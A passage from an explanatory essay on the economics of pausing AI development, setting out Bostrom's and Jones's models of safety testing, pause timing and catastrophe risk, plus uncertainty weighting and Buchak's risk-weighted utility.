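Both fixed pauses are worse than proceeding. The flexible pause is better than proceeding, but only because the tests could change the decision. If political pressure or competition would force the lab to resume after a year regardless of the results, the tests would be worth nothing.

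Proceeding now would also be better for people alive today if there were more than about a 6% chance that a pause would become permanent. Bostrom suggests this could happen without anyone intending it. The people in charge may usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they may prefer to wait a few decades. By then, younger people will have replaced them and may prefer to wait again.

Bostrom added imperfect safety tests to a more detailed model. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10% risk usually passes, while one with a 95% risk usually fails several times in a row. In one scenario, using the tests raised the average wait from 1.5 years to 3.0 and lowered the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortened the average wait from 6.3 years to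 4.2 and raised the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected utility increased by 1.7% in the first scenario and 3.0% in the second, so better information can be a reason to resume sooner as well as to wait.

The best time to pause also depends on how much researchers can learn. Bostrom favors moving quickly until AI is capable enough to launch as a superintelligence, then pausing briefly before releasing it, because researchers could study the actual system and use it to help with their work. In his model, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the following year, which together nearly halve the risk. If the risk started at 20% and progress slowed to 5% a year after that, it would be best to launch when the slowdown began.

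This plan keeps the option to pause only if developers can still stop later. They would have to recognize a dangerous system, keep control of it during testing, and resist pressure from competitors close behind. Someone who doubts any of this has a reason to pause earlier, even though researchers would learn less. An early pause is also easier to undo than a catastrophe, since a government can lift a pause that proves unnecessary.

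### What the formula leaves out

A person who is uncertain about the probabilities can still do the calculation. If the losses from a pause are fixed, they can average the estimates, weighting each by how much they trust it. Someone who thinks the 5% estimate has a 90% chance of being right and the 75% estimate has a 10% chance should use 12%. A little trust in a very high estimate can more than double the risk that a person should act on. The formula doesn't determine how much trust each estimate deserves, which is what people disagree about most.

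The loss from pausing may also be linked to the risk. Jones observes that AI is most likely to threaten humanity's existence in the same circumstances where it could raise living standards the most. If AI is less powerful than expected, both the danger and the loss from waiting will be small. Combining an average risk with an average benefit therefore overstates the value of proceeding, because the benefits are largest where people are least likely to survive to enjoy them.

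Many outcomes lie between success and extinction, and some may be worse than extinction. If a catastrophe left the world half as good as success, the break-even loss for cutting its probability from 10% to 5% would fall from 5.3% to 2.6%. If it led to lasting misery as bad as success is good, the break-even loss would rise to 10.5%. A pause could also change which of these outcomes occurs, for example by making tyranny more likely. In that case, a single probability of catastrophe is not enough to compare the options.

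Jones's expected-utility model treats a certainty that 10% of people will die and a 10% chance that everyone will die as equally bad, because each person faces the same risk either way. Jones notes that many people feel the second is worse, which would lower the extinction risk they should accept. Someone can hold that view without giving certainty extra weight, by counting the loss of all future generations as a further harm.

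Others reject expected utility itself. In Buchak's theory, with the moderately cautious attitude *R*(*p*) = *p*², the break-even cost becomes 1 − ((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁))². That gives 9.8% for eliminating a 5% risk, 10.2% for cutting 10% to 5%, and 30.6% for cutting 50% to 40%. All three are nearly double the figures under expected utility, and their order is unchanged. A person with this attitude would give up more for a pause in every case, but would still give up slightly more to cut a risk from 10% to 5% than to eliminate a 5% risk.
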